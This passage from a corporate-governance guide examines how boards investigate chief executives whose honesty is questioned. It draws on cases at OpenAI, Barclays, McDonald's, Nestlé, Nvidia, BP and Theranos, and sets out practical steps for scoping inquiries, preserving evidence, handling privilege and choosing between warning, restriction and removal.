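The directors also learned by chance who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. In the summer of 2023, Hagey reported, a director at a dinner party overheard someone complaining about where the fund's profits went. Over the following months, the board learned that Altman personally owned the fund. Toner said that Altman had claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the directors that he owned the fund. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had received no profits from the fund. He gave up control of it in the spring of 2024.

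Even if OpenAI's explanation is right and Altman gained nothing from the fund, the board needed to know who controlled it, because directors can't judge whether a conflict of interest is harmless if they don't know about it.

| Episode | Supported by documents or public statements | Dependent on recollection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | The release date | That the directors had no warning | Altman disputed Toner's memory and said the board had discussed release plans |
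| GPT-4 additions | The safety board's approvals, which Toner reportedly checked | What Altman told the directors | Altman has denied being dishonest in general |
| Test in India | Microsoft's confirmation | What Altman knew, and that he did not mention it | Altman has denied being dishonest in general |
| Startup fund | Securities filings showing Altman's control | What he told the directors about his interests | OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and brought him no profit |

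In every row, the claim about candor itself depends at least partly on someone's memory of what Altman said or left out. Minutes recording his assurances would have made each claim much easier to prove or disprove.

Former directors Toner and McCauley testified to jurors by video in May 2026. Toner said the board was troubled by a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's behavior. She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him, Piedmont Exedra reported. She added that the board had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

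Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Two years earlier, OpenAI had answered Toner's podcast interview by citing an outside review, which concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not led to the dismissal. That reply does not address her main complaint, because a board may have no objection to a product's safety and still object to false information about who approved it.

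Only one of the four discoveries, about the GPT-4 additions, came from a director deliberately checking. The directors learned of the others from a social network, a chance meeting and a dinner party. Regular conversations with staff could have revealed the Indian test sooner, and an annual questionnaire asking executives to list every entity they control would have covered the fund.

The directors also seem to have been slow to compare their doubts. Toner was reportedly asking for proof of the approvals in the winter of 2022, and Sutskever has testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. Yet Sutskever confided his concerns to Toner and her fellow directors only in 2023, before he sent them his memo, and Toner said this was a starting point for the decision. If someone had privately asked each director about any concerns at the start of that year,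 their shared doubts might have come out months earlier, when the board still had time to request documents and hear Altman's explanations.

### The Barclays letter about Jeffrey Epstein

Barclays' directors asked their chief executive, Jes Staley, about his ties to the financier Jeffrey Epstein, then passed his answer on to a regulator. Staley, who had earlier tried to identify an anonymous letter writer, had known Epstein since about 2000, when Staley worked at the bank JPMorgan and Epstein was its client. Epstein pleaded guilty to sex offenses in Florida in 2008. After his arrest on federal sex trafficking charges in July 2019, newspapers wrote about his ties to Staley.

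On August 15 the FCA, the UK financial regulator, called Nigel Higgins, the Barclays chairman, to ask what the bank had done to satisfy itself about those ties. *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), a ruling by the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to FCA decisions, describes the bank's response. Higgins, another director and Bob Hoyt, the general counsel, each spoke to Staley separately. Staff searched the bank's records and found that Epstein had never been a customer. The bank first planned to send the FCA a letter from Staley himself, but after a discussion that included his lawyer, it decided to write in its own name.

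Barclays told the FCA in the letter, sent on October 8, that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". It attributed the first claim to Staley but stated the second as fact. According to the FCA, Barclays had asked Staley to confirm that the wording was fair and accurate, and he had said he was comfortable with it.

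In November JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found documents about the relationship, and the FCA used its legal powers to obtain the emails. In them, Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The two men had emailed and phoned each other until late October 2015, about a month before Staley started at Barclays. The FCA's case concerned only the letter, and it did not allege that Staley took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them.

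Staley said in his defense that the letter was meant to assure the FCA that neither he nor the bank had any part in Epstein's crimes, not to define the relationship. He also argued that "contact" meant meeting in person. In an earlier procedural decision, the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), the judge recorded Staley's claim that Higgins and Hoyt already knew he had had a "professional, fairly close relationship" with Epstein.

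The tribunal accepted part of this. It found that the last proven meeting was in April 2015, which could count as well before December. But it held that "contact" in ordinary English includes emails and calls, as Staley eventually conceded under cross-examination. He also conceded that he "misspoke" when he said the relationship was not close. The tribunal rejected the distinction between professional and personal closeness, noting that Staley had trusted Epstein with confidential business information and sought his career advice.

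The tribunal had to decide whether Staley knew the letter was inaccurate or had made an honest mistake. On June 26, 2025, it ruled that he had known when he approved the letter and had recklessly misled the FCA, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), a summary by barristers who acted for the FCA. The tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles in finance but cut the proposed fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had since refused him deferred shares.

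Barclays could easily have caught the error by comparing the draft with what Staley had already said. In July 2019 he had told the *New York Times* that he and Epstein had been professionally close and "on good personal terms". Stephen Doherty, the bank's head of corporate relations, had dealt with press questions about Epstein that month and in October 2015, when he advised Staley to have no further contact with Epstein. Given that advice, anyone drafting the letter should have asked exactly when the contact had stopped.

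Higgins, Hoyt and the other director had three separate conversations, but all three were with Staley, so their agreement added little. The search of the bank's records could not help much either, because the relationship had developed mostly while Staley worked elsewhere. A more precise question would have been harder to answer misleadingly: "On what date did you last meet, call, email or text him?" (BP's board later relied on its chief executive's assurances about his personal relationships, with a similar result.)

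Neither Higgins nor the FCA official who had called him clearly remembered what they had said, and the tribunal criticized the FCA for failing to keep adequate records of the calls. Staley's defense depended partly on how much the FCA had asked, and a short note written after each call could have settled that question.

The decisive evidence was in JPMorgan's email system, which Barclays had no power to search. Barclays could have asked Staley to request his old emails, though JPMorgan might have refused. If that failed, the letter could have told the FCA that Barclays was relying on Staley's word and that JPMorgan probably held the relevant emails. The FCA had the power to obtain them.

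## Investigating the chief executive

Barclays' directors could question Staley but could not read the emails that contradicted him. Such messages are often on the company's own servers, and a board that opens a formal investigation can have investigators search the servers and can require employees to answer questions. The board's choices in the first few days about who investigates, what they look into and what they collect largely determine what the inquiry can find. McDonald's and Nestlé each investigated a chief executive twice and reached a different conclusion the second time.

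### Choosing the investigators and their scope

Neither the chief executive nor anyone whose job depends on the chief executive should have a part in choosing the investigators. The board normally gives the matter to a special committee of two or three independent directors. These directors should not have approved or vouched for the conduct under investigation, and should have no close business or social ties to the chief executive.

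Courts take a broad view of such ties. In 2003 the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the conclusion of a committee at the software company Oracle, which had investigated alleged insider trading by the chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors or officers. Both committee members were Stanford professors. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford, another was a major donor to it, and Ellison had given it money and had considered giving more. The judge held that the committee had failed to prove its independence, though he did not doubt the professors' honesty. Ellison later won the case, so the committee may well have been right about him.

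The committee then hires a law firm. The company's usual firm knows the business and can start the same day, but it has earned its fees from the executives and may have advised on the events under investigation, as Vinson & Elkins had at Enron. The committee should sign the engagement letter itself and have the lawyers report only to its members. Walmart chose an even less independent investigator in 2005, after a former lawyer at its Mexican subsidiary said that the subsidiary had bribed officials for building permits. According to a 2012 investigation by the *New York Times*, headquarters handed the inquiry to the subsidiary's own general counsel, one of the people the informant had accused. He soon reported finding no clear evidence of bribery.

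The next step is to write down the scope. In the invented case from earlier, the chief executive tells the product team that the lawyers have cleared a launch. If the committee asks only whether the lawyers cleared it, the general counsel can answer in a minute, and the board will learn nothing about what the chief executive knew. A more useful scope would have four questions:

- What did the chief executive tell the product team and the board about the legal review, and when?
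- What had the lawyers told the chief executive by then?
- Has the chief executive made similar claims of approval in the past two years, and were they true?
- Did the chief executive answer the board's later questions about the launch truthfully?

The third question takes the most work, because someone has to find the other claims and check each one. A committee short of time could have the lawyers check a random sample, but it should not drop the question, because five false claims of approval are less likely than one to be a misunderstanding. "Is the chief executive honest?" would be too broad, since no amount of evidence would settle it and any executive could fairly call it a fishing expedition. The scope should let the lawyers ask to expand the investigation if they find something unexpected.

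### Securing devices and messages

The lawyers should have the evidence copied before the chief executive learns of the inquiry. Email, shared files and system logs are mostly on servers, so technical staff can copy them and switch off automatic deletion without touching anyone's laptop. If the head of technology is close to the chief executive, an outside forensic firm can do the work under the committee's authority.

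Phones are harder to collect because someone has to ask for them. Usually, a director and a lawyer meet the chief executive without warning, explain that there is an inquiry, and take the company's devices at that meeting. The company may have no right to a personal phone unless a contract or policy gives it that right, but the committee can ask for consent and note a refusal. Nobody can recover a message that has disappeared from both ends of a conversation, but the other person may have kept a screenshot.

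Lawyers also send employees a written notice to keep relevant records, which protects the company if there is a lawsuit. Anyone who reads the notice will know that an investigation has begun, so the records have to be copied before it is sent.

### Interviewing the witnesses and the subject

The lawyers should start by interviewing people who heard the disputed statements or can contradict them. Sutskever did not call these people before he sent his memo. Each witness should talk to the lawyers alone, answer open questions before seeing any documents, and say which parts of the account are secondhand. The lawyers usually interview the chief executive last, when they know enough to notice omissions.

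Investigators then have to decide when to reveal their evidence. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of holding evidence back in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*. Each of 82 police trainees questioned a volunteer who had or had not committed a mock theft. Half of the trainees had learned to ask about the facts before disclosing the evidence, and they judged guilt or innocence correctly about 85% of the time. The untrained half were correct 56% of the time, which is close to the usual result in lie detection experiments. Guilty volunteers who did not know about the evidence tended to contradict it.

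A chief executive with a lawyer in the room will be more careful than a student in an experiment, so the gain is probably smaller in practice. But the method adds no expense, and it can also help an honest executive, because an account that matches documents the executive has not seen counts strongly in their favor.

The lawyers can fairly withhold evidence from the chief executive only for a while. Before the inquiry ends, they should present every serious allegation, show the documents behind it, allow time for a reply, and follow up on any new witness or record the reply mentions. They may sometimes have to hide who made the complaint, but they can nearly always describe what it is about.

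### Privilege, and what goes on paper

Legal privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The US Supreme Court applied it to corporate investigations in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The general counsel of Upjohn, a drug company, had sent managers questionnaires about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The court held that privilege protected the answers but not the underlying facts, so the tax authorities could still ask the managers what they had done.

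The attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so lawyers begin an interview with an "Upjohn warning", which tells the witness that they represent the company and that the company may later disclose what the witness says. The separate work product doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It protects their opinions more strongly than the facts they collect.

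These rules lead many lawyers to avoid transcripts and instead write interview memos that mix what the witness said with the lawyer's own impressions, since a court is less likely to order a company to hand over such memos. As a result, there may be no record of the witness's exact words, which can decide a dispute about candor.

The rules also give companies a reason to publish little. If a company releases a full report, opponents will argue that it has given up privilege over the report and perhaps over the interviews behind it. Oral disclosure carries some risk too. In 2017 a federal court in Florida ruled that a law firm had effectively handed over its interview notes by summarizing them orally for the SEC, so the firm had to produce the notes to the SEC's opponents in the case.

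Legal privilege may not keep an investigation of a chief executive confidential. Shareholders can sometimes obtain privileged documents if they show good cause. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Walmart to give a pension fund its internal papers on how it had handled the Mexican inquiry. The chief executive may also be able to read the file, because most chief executives are directors, and a Delaware director is normally entitled to see the legal advice the company receives. That can include advice a few worried directors quietly get from the company's usual lawyer. Under *Kalisman v. Friedman*, a 2013 Court of Chancery decision, a board can prevent this by openly forming a special committee with its own lawyer, or by withholding advice once the director and the company are clearly adversaries.

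Finally, the committee chooses between a written and an oral report. A written report requires the lawyers to support each finding with evidence, and directors who join later can read it. But plaintiffs can demand it, and someone may leak it. An oral briefing is quicker and easier to protect from disclosure, but directors may remember it differently, and everyone else then depends on their memories. A reasonable compromise is a full written report that the committee's lawyers keep, with a shorter account of the facts for publication.

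Companies can publish detailed findings if they choose to, even while facing lawsuits, as Wells Fargo did in April 2017. Staff at the bank had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission, and its independent directors released a report of more than 100 pages by the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The report covered what managers had told the board. Several directors had left a 2015 committee meeting thinking that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees over the practice, and they learned from a 2016 settlement with regulators that the figure was about 5,300.

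### Easterbrook's emails at McDonald's

In October 2019 McDonald's heard that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, was in a relationship with an employee, which company policy forbade. Outside lawyers interviewed both of them, and each said the relationship was consensual and had consisted of messages and video calls. According to the lawsuit McDonald's later filed, Easterbrook also told the lawyers he had never had a physical relationship with any employee. The lawyers looked at his company phone and found nothing to contradict him. The board dismissed him at the start of November, without cause, so he kept stock awards worth tens of millions of dollars.

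In July 2020 the company received an anonymous report alleging that Easterbrook had a sexual relationship with a different employee while he was chief executive. This time investigators searched the company's email servers. McDonald's said they found dozens of explicit photographs and videos of women, some of them employees, that Easterbrook had sent from his work account to his personal one. The company alleged that he had physical relationships with three employees in the year before his dismissal and approved a stock grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of them. The company said he had deleted the emails from his phone, but copies remained on its servers.

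McDonald's sued Easterbrook in August 2020 to recover his severance. He asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company already had the evidence on its own systems when it agreed to the severance. The court refused. His argument is a weak defense for someone accused of hiding the truth, but it is a fair criticism of the first inquiry, because nobody looked for that evidence until nine months later.

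McDonald's and Easterbrook settled the case in December 2021. Easterbrook returned cash and stock that McDonald's valued at more than $105 million and apologized for failing at times to uphold the company's values. In January 2023 the SEC found that he had misled investors about the circumstances of his dismissal. It fined him $400,000 and barred him for five years from serving as an officer or director of a listed company. He consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also faulted McDonald's for not telling investors that it had used its discretion in treating the dismissal as without cause, but it did not fine the company, citing its cooperation.

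The lawyers in 2019 had some reason to stop where they did. They had one allegation, matching accounts from the two participants, and a phone that seemed to support them. But both participants had a motive to play down the relationship. Easterbrook also controlled the phone, although he could not edit the server. The accounts and the phone could therefore look innocent whether or not he was telling the truth.

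### Freixe and the second inquiry at Nestlé

Laurent Freixe became chief executive of Nestlé, the Swiss food company, in September 2024. In the spring of 2025, employees used its internal hotline to report that he was in a relationship with a subordinate. According to press reports, an internal inquiry did not substantiate the complaint. The complaints continued, and the company opened a second inquiry under Paul Bulcke, the chairman, and Pablo Isla, the lead independent director, with help from outside lawyers. On September 1, 2025, Nestlé announced that it had dismissed Freixe over an undisclosed romantic relationship with a direct subordinate, which breached its code of conduct. He received no severance.

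Nestlé defended its handling of the complaint by saying that the external inquiry began shortly after the internal one and that the outcome showed it had taken the allegations seriously. Its point about speed is reasonable, since the whole process took only a few months, but its defense does not explain why the first inquiry failed. Nestlé has not published the evidence from either inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the second team found new documents, heard from new witnesses or judged the same material differently.

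| | Investigator | Scope | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, 2019 | Outside lawyers | One reported relationship | Interviews with both participants; Easterbrook's phone | Dismissal without cause |
| McDonald's, 2020 | The company | A second reported relationship, then others | Emails and attachments on the company's servers | Lawsuit and recovery of more than $105 million |
| Nestlé, first | Company staff | A reported relationship with a subordinate | Not published | Complaint not substantiated |
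| Nestlé, second | Outside lawyers, under the chairman and the lead independent director | The same relationship | Not published | Dismissal without severance |

The Nestlé case supports hiring outside investigators when the alternative is to have employees investigate their own chief executive, since employees have every reason to be cautious. At McDonald's, however, how the search was done mattered more than who did it. The outside lawyers the company hired in 2019 missed evidence that it later found in its own email.

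The two cases show that a finding of "not substantiated" can be weak evidence that a complaint is false. A board that receives this finding should ask what the investigators searched, whom they interviewed, and whether the search would have found the evidence if the complaint were true. The cases can't show how often first inquiries are wrong, because boards rarely investigate the same person twice without a new complaint, and a second inquiry that confirms the first seldom makes the news.

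### WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and the company agreed four days later to reinstate him. Then, on December 8, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the events behind the dismissal and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from the board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who led the committee, had joined the board as part of the agreement to reinstate Altman.

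The firm finished its investigation in March 2024. OpenAI announced that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and others. The firm looked at problems people had raised with the old board and others it found itself. The new board then unanimously backed Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat.

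OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words. These were the main findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision had not come from worries about safety, security, how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
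- The old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond.
- The old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's second finding was that the old board had accurately explained why it acted when it said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". This leaves open whether the directors were right about him. The last finding, that his conduct did not mandate removal, does not settle the question either, because a board is almost never obliged to dismiss anyone. A lawyer could truthfully write the same about a chief executive who had misled directors several times.

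The summary does not answer the central question of whether Altman told the board things he knew to be false. It does not mention the safety approvals for GPT-4, the ownership of the startup fund or any other episode that Toner and McCauley later described. OpenAI did not name the witnesses, release any documents or say what Altman told the investigators about particular accusations.

OpenAI said that WilmerHale had briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions, and did not mention a written report. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported, citing people involved in the inquiry, that the firm had never written one and had given its findings to Taylor and Summers orally. OpenAI's description is consistent with this but does not confirm it. If the magazine is right, a director who joined later could not read the findings and would have to ask someone who had heard them.

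There is a reasonable case that the review was adequate. Neither Taylor nor Summers had voted on the dismissal, so they had no earlier vote to defend. The firm had three months and many documents, and it interviewed the people involved, including former directors. The published findings confirm that the old board gave its true reasons and acted within its authority, so they do not simply vindicate Altman. They also dispelled some damaging rumors, such as that the directors had discovered a financial fraud. The committee's job was to advise the board on whether to keep Altman, which did not require publishing anything. Protecting privilege was a legitimate reason to say little, especially with lawsuits under way, including one Musk had filed a week earlier.

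The first objection to the investigation is its timing. By December, OpenAI had already rehired Altman after nearly all of its staff threatened to leave. The committee was in effect deciding whether to reopen a decision that had saved the company, a position in which anyone would find it hard to welcome bad news. In a joint statement responding to the findings, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The published summary contains no finding on whether any of those things had happened. Wells Fargo's directors had published what managers told the board even though the company faced lawsuits. OpenAI could have listed the main disputed statements and said briefly whether the evidence supported each.

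The criticism of what OpenAI published seems stronger than the criticism of the inquiry itself. WilmerHale may have investigated every episode thoroughly and told Taylor and Summers exactly what it found, and nothing public rules this out. But people who cite the review as proof that Altman was or was not honest with the board are relying on a finding that nobody has published. When the same episodes came up in court in 2026, the jury had to rely largely on witnesses' memories two and a half years after the dismissal.

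### Nvidia's inquiry into Jensen Huang

In November 2026, the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had to decide how much of its chief executive's account to believe during an ongoing investigation. On November 6, news broke of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought Nvidia's chips, and US intelligence agencies suspected her of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, went to Jensen Huang's home to ask whether the report was true, according to The Information's *Sex, Lies and AI Chips*. The news had already alerted Jensen Huang, so the company had probably lost any chance to secure his devices quietly.

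On November 8 Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate with outside lawyers. The board also said it had confidence in Huang, even though the lawyers had not started yet. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Huang resigned on November 11. CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal* says this was less than a week after the relationship became public.

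Huang's candor was at issue, although the board did not say so at first. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* reports that on November 17 Harvey Jones, the chairman, told analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily after the disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Tian's opinion article *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* (2026) says that Jones told employees the next day that the directors had also acted over a "lack of candor". The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *Wired*, adds that several sources described dishonesty, not the affair, as the board's main reason.

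The most specific public evidence concerns what Huang told his colleagues. Two people and internal messages seen by Reuters indicated that he had misled Teter and the chief marketing officer about the nature of the relationship, according to AsiaOne's *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say* (2026). Misleading the general counsel matters to directors because they rely on the general counsel's advice, but it is not the same as misleading the board. In a public post on November 17, Huang wrote that he had made "serious mistakes" in his personal life and deeply regretted the problems he had created for the board. He also offered to return.

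The board at first refused, but on November 23 it voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia said the directors had held "a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang" and were now satisfied with his candor. They had also received input from senior US officials, and on that basis were confident that his return posed no risk to national security. President Trump said he had convinced the board to take Huang back, and Nvidia's shares rose by about a third that day (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

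The only basis Nvidia's directors gave for trusting Huang's word was that they had talked to him. They were entitled to change their minds, and he may have given them a full and convincing explanation, but Barclays' directors had relied on the same kind of evidence when they vouched for Staley. Nvidia's board had a former prosecutor investigating and could have waited for his findings, perhaps with Huang back in a limited role.

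Kim's findings may not settle the matter either. Nvidia has described the investigation as a response to reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang. That description presents him as a possible victim and does not mention what he told the directors or Teter. The company says the inquiry will continue to its conclusion with Huang's cooperation, and the committee could still expand it to cover those statements.

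A new dispute has since arisen over how he left. Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, at a hearing that also covered his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang and the smuggling of chips to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He told the senators that he had resigned voluntarily, and pointed to a relationship with an Nvidia employee. Semafor then reported that at least one director had urged him to resign before an important board meeting, according to Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026). CBS News had earlier reported that the board was preparing to oust him. These accounts could all be true, since a person can choose to resign because he is about to be removed, but a candid answer would normally mention the pressure.

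Senators at the hearing discussed subpoenaing the directors, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026). Privilege may protect the advice Kim's firm has given the directors, but it would not normally cover what Huang told them in ordinary conversation. They may therefore have to testify about the discussions that satisfied them.

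## Deciding whether to warn, restrict or remove

A board that has investigated its chief executive has several options between doing nothing and dismissal, and most require less proof than a court would.

### The options and the proof each needs

| Option | When it fits | What the board should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | One misstatement of limited importance, perhaps a careless one | What the chief executive said, and a record that contradicts it |
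| Required correction | Other people still rely on a false statement | That the statement is wrong, whether or not the chief executive knew |
| Limits on acting alone | The problem is confined to one kind of statement or decision | Repeated errors of that kind, or one serious error |
| Suspension with pay | The chief executive could interfere with an inquiry | A credible allegation, and a specific risk to evidence or witnesses |
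| Removal | Most directors can no longer rely on the chief executive's word | Honest reasons, based on adequate information |
| Dismissal for cause | The conduct meets the contract's definition of misconduct | Proof that would persuade a judge or arbitrator |

A board can combine a warning with a restriction. Suppose a chief executive told the product team that the lawyers had cleared a launch, when they had cleared only an earlier version. A warning and a correction may be enough. The warning should quote the false statement and explain what the directors will do if it happens again. The chief executive should send the correction to everyone who heard the original claim, since the product team may still be relying on it. The board could also rule that no launch goes ahead until the general counsel has written to the directors.

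Limits on a chief executive's authority work only where someone can enforce them. A board can require a second signature on contracts, but it can't supervise every conversation, so limits do little to stop a chief executive from telling two colleagues different things. Limits can also be expensive, because many American employment contracts let an executive resign for "good reason" and collect severance if the board substantially reduces their authority. The board's lawyers should read the executive's contract before the directors impose any limits.

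The directors of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, tried several of these steps in turn. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026) describes how, in August 2024, three independent directors demanded that the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, give them a budget, notice of new stores before the company committed to them, and a chance to hear from other managers. That November, one of his deputies told them about a new site minutes before the company announced it. When they named four managers he could bring to a meeting, he brought none of them.

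In March 2025 the directors replaced the board's chair, a longtime ally of Demoulas. That spring they heard that Demoulas's deputies were preparing staff for a walkout, and in May they suspended him with pay while a law firm investigated. They dismissed him after mediation failed. Demoulas testified that he had known of no walkout plans, but Laster did not find him credible.

The judge, Laster, upheld Demoulas's suspension and dismissal in April 2026. Demoulas had proved that he ran the stores well and that business problems were not why the directors acted, but Laster held that directors may consider more than business performance. One director, Jay Hachigian, conceded that he had no way to judge the credibility of the walkout reports and had not tried to verify them. Laster still found it rational for the directors to act on two reports that appeared unconnected.

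This ruling gives directors a lot of legal protection, but it is a poor guide to how thoroughly they should check a concern before acting on it. A court asks whether they acted in good faith, and directors who act in good faith on a rumor can still dismiss an honest executive.

### Losing trust and proving a lie

A Delaware company's board can normally remove a chief executive without cause, but what the company then has to pay depends on the contract. American contracts commonly define cause as a serious crime, willful misconduct or a material breach, and many require the company to give the executive written notice and time to fix the problem. Lying to the board can count as cause, but the company usually has to prove that the executive knew the statement was false.

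The same evidence can justify removing a leader without justifying dismissal for cause. Suppose directors think there is a 40% chance that the chief executive deliberately lied about a safety test. They can reasonably remove the executive because they can no longer rely on that person's word. But to defend a dismissal for cause in a civil case, the company would have to show that a deliberate lie was more likely than not, so on the directors' own estimate it should lose.

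A board can end an executive's authority at once and wait until an investigation is complete to settle the reason and the financial terms.

### BP and Bernard Looney

In May 2022, the board of the British oil company BP received anonymous allegations about relationships between Bernard Looney, the chief executive, and colleagues. The directors reviewed the allegations with outside lawyers. Looney disclosed a small number of relationships from before he became chief executive, and the board found no breach of the code of conduct, according to BP (2023). The directors still asked him for assurances about his disclosure of past relationships and his future behavior, which he gave in July 2022.

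BP received similar allegations the following year and opened a new investigation with outside lawyers. On September 12, 2023, Looney told the company that he had not been fully transparent. He accepted that he had not given details of all the relationships and had been obliged to disclose more. He resigned the same day. The board postponed any decision about his pay because the investigation was not finished.

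On December 13, BP's board announced in *Remuneration for former CEO* (2023) that it had found Looney had "knowingly misled the board" with inaccurate and incomplete assurances, and that this was serious misconduct. It dismissed him without notice, ending the 12-month notice period that had been running since his resignation.

Looney's September admission was narrower than this finding. He accepted that his disclosure was incomplete but, in BP's account, did not say he had meant to mislead anyone. BP did not publish the wording of his assurances, so outsiders cannot tell whether he could have understood the board's question more narrowly than the directors intended. The finding is still plausible because a person is unlikely to forget relationships with colleagues when a board has just asked about them.

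Looney's assurances made the board's eventual decision much simpler, although the truth emerged only after someone made new allegations 14 months later. In 2022 the directors knew of no conduct that broke the company's rules. Because Looney had answered a direct question, they could later compare his answer with the facts, without having to decide whether each relationship was itself misconduct. A board that can't prove anything yet can get the same benefit by asking a precise question and keeping the answer in writing.

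BP said Looney would lose up to £32.4 million, including £24.9 million in share awards he had not yet received. BP valued those awards as if the company had met every performance target. Energy Voice reported the following March that the final figure was closer to £28.8 million.

### Whether to hear the executive first

Looney gave the board his own account before it made its finding. Directors considering removal sometimes prefer to act before hearing from the leader, and Delaware law mostly lets them. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2013), another case before Laster, the board of a software company had removed its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, at a regular meeting without warning him. Klaassen held most of the voting power and asked the court to rule that he was still chief executive. He lost, mainly because he had gone along with the change for months before objecting. Delaware's Supreme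 Court upheld the decision in 2014 and noted that a board need not announce the agenda of a regular meeting in advance.

British law is stricter. Chief executives there are usually employees too, and a tribunal can find a dismissal unfair if the employer did not first put the allegations to the employee and listen to the answer.

Even when the law doesn't require a hearing, holding one can correct a mistake. As an invented example, suppose an inquiry leaves directors 85% sure that the chief executive lied, and that an innocent executive could produce a convincing document or witness 60% of the time, but a guilty one only 5% of the time. About one hearing in eight would produce such evidence, which would cut the probability of a lie from 85% to 32%. If the executive produced nothing, the probability would rise to 93%, and the board could act with more confidence. A hearing that takes an afternoon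 can be worthwhile even if it changes few decisions.

The argument against a hearing is that it warns the executive, who can then delete messages, threaten witnesses or lobby directors one at a time before the vote. A chief executive with enough shares can replace the directors before they vote. Fear of such pressure is reasonable, because Staley had his security staff search for an anonymous letter writer and Fastow wanted to fire Watkins.

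Most of these dangers come from leaving the executive in charge between the warning and the vote. A board can copy the records, suspend the executive with pay, forbid contact with witnesses, and hold the hearing within a few days. WorldCom's audit committee gave Sullivan a weekend to put his defense in writing, even though the auditors already had the ledger entries. Hearing the executive first seems right in most cases, except when the executive could replace the board before the hearing. The directors may then have to vote first, but they can still offer a prompt hearing and promise to reconsider. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without hearing his answer to the accusations, so they never tested their evidence against it.

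### How the Theranos board changed its mind

A hearing can also go wrong if the directors treat it as a negotiation. In March 2008 two Theranos executives, Todd Surdey and Michael Esquivel, told two directors that the revenue projections given to the board were exaggerated. The board held an emergency meeting. According to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, its four members agreed to remove Elizabeth Holmes, then in her early twenties, because she was too young and inexperienced, and to have one of them, Tom Brodeen, run the company until they found a permanent replacement. Carreyrou later told an audience at Stanford that the directors had decided the company "needed to be led by an adult" (Waikar, 2018).

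They then called Holmes in to tell her. Over the next two hours she acknowledged problems with her management, promised to be more transparent, and talked them out of it. Brodeen, who did not much want to leave retirement to run a company in a field he did not know, stayed neutral while she regained the support of the other three.

According to MacPherson and London's timeline in *The Quixotic Belief in Corporate “Unicorns”*, Holmes promptly fired Surdey and Esquivel. In December 2013 she pushed through a resolution that gave each of her shares 100 votes. She then held 99.7% of the voting power, so the board could no longer remove her.

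The Theranos directors had reason to hear Holmes, but they should have asked for her account before making their decision, rather than letting her argue about it afterward. In Carreyrou's telling, she mostly offered contrition and promises. Her promises to do better, even if sincere, gave the directors little evidence of whether the projections were false or whether she knew.

Even directors who wanted to give her another chance could have protected themselves. They could have put her promises in writing with a date for review, had someone else check the next set of projections, and barred her from dismissing Surdey or Esquivel without the board's consent. Someone willing to serve as interim chief executive would also have given them a real alternative. The simplest safeguard is to ask the executive to leave the room after answering questions and before the vote.

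### Whether small deceptions add up

Holmes's directors had a serious allegation to consider. The decision is harder when a chief executive has told many small lies, none of which would justify removal on its own.

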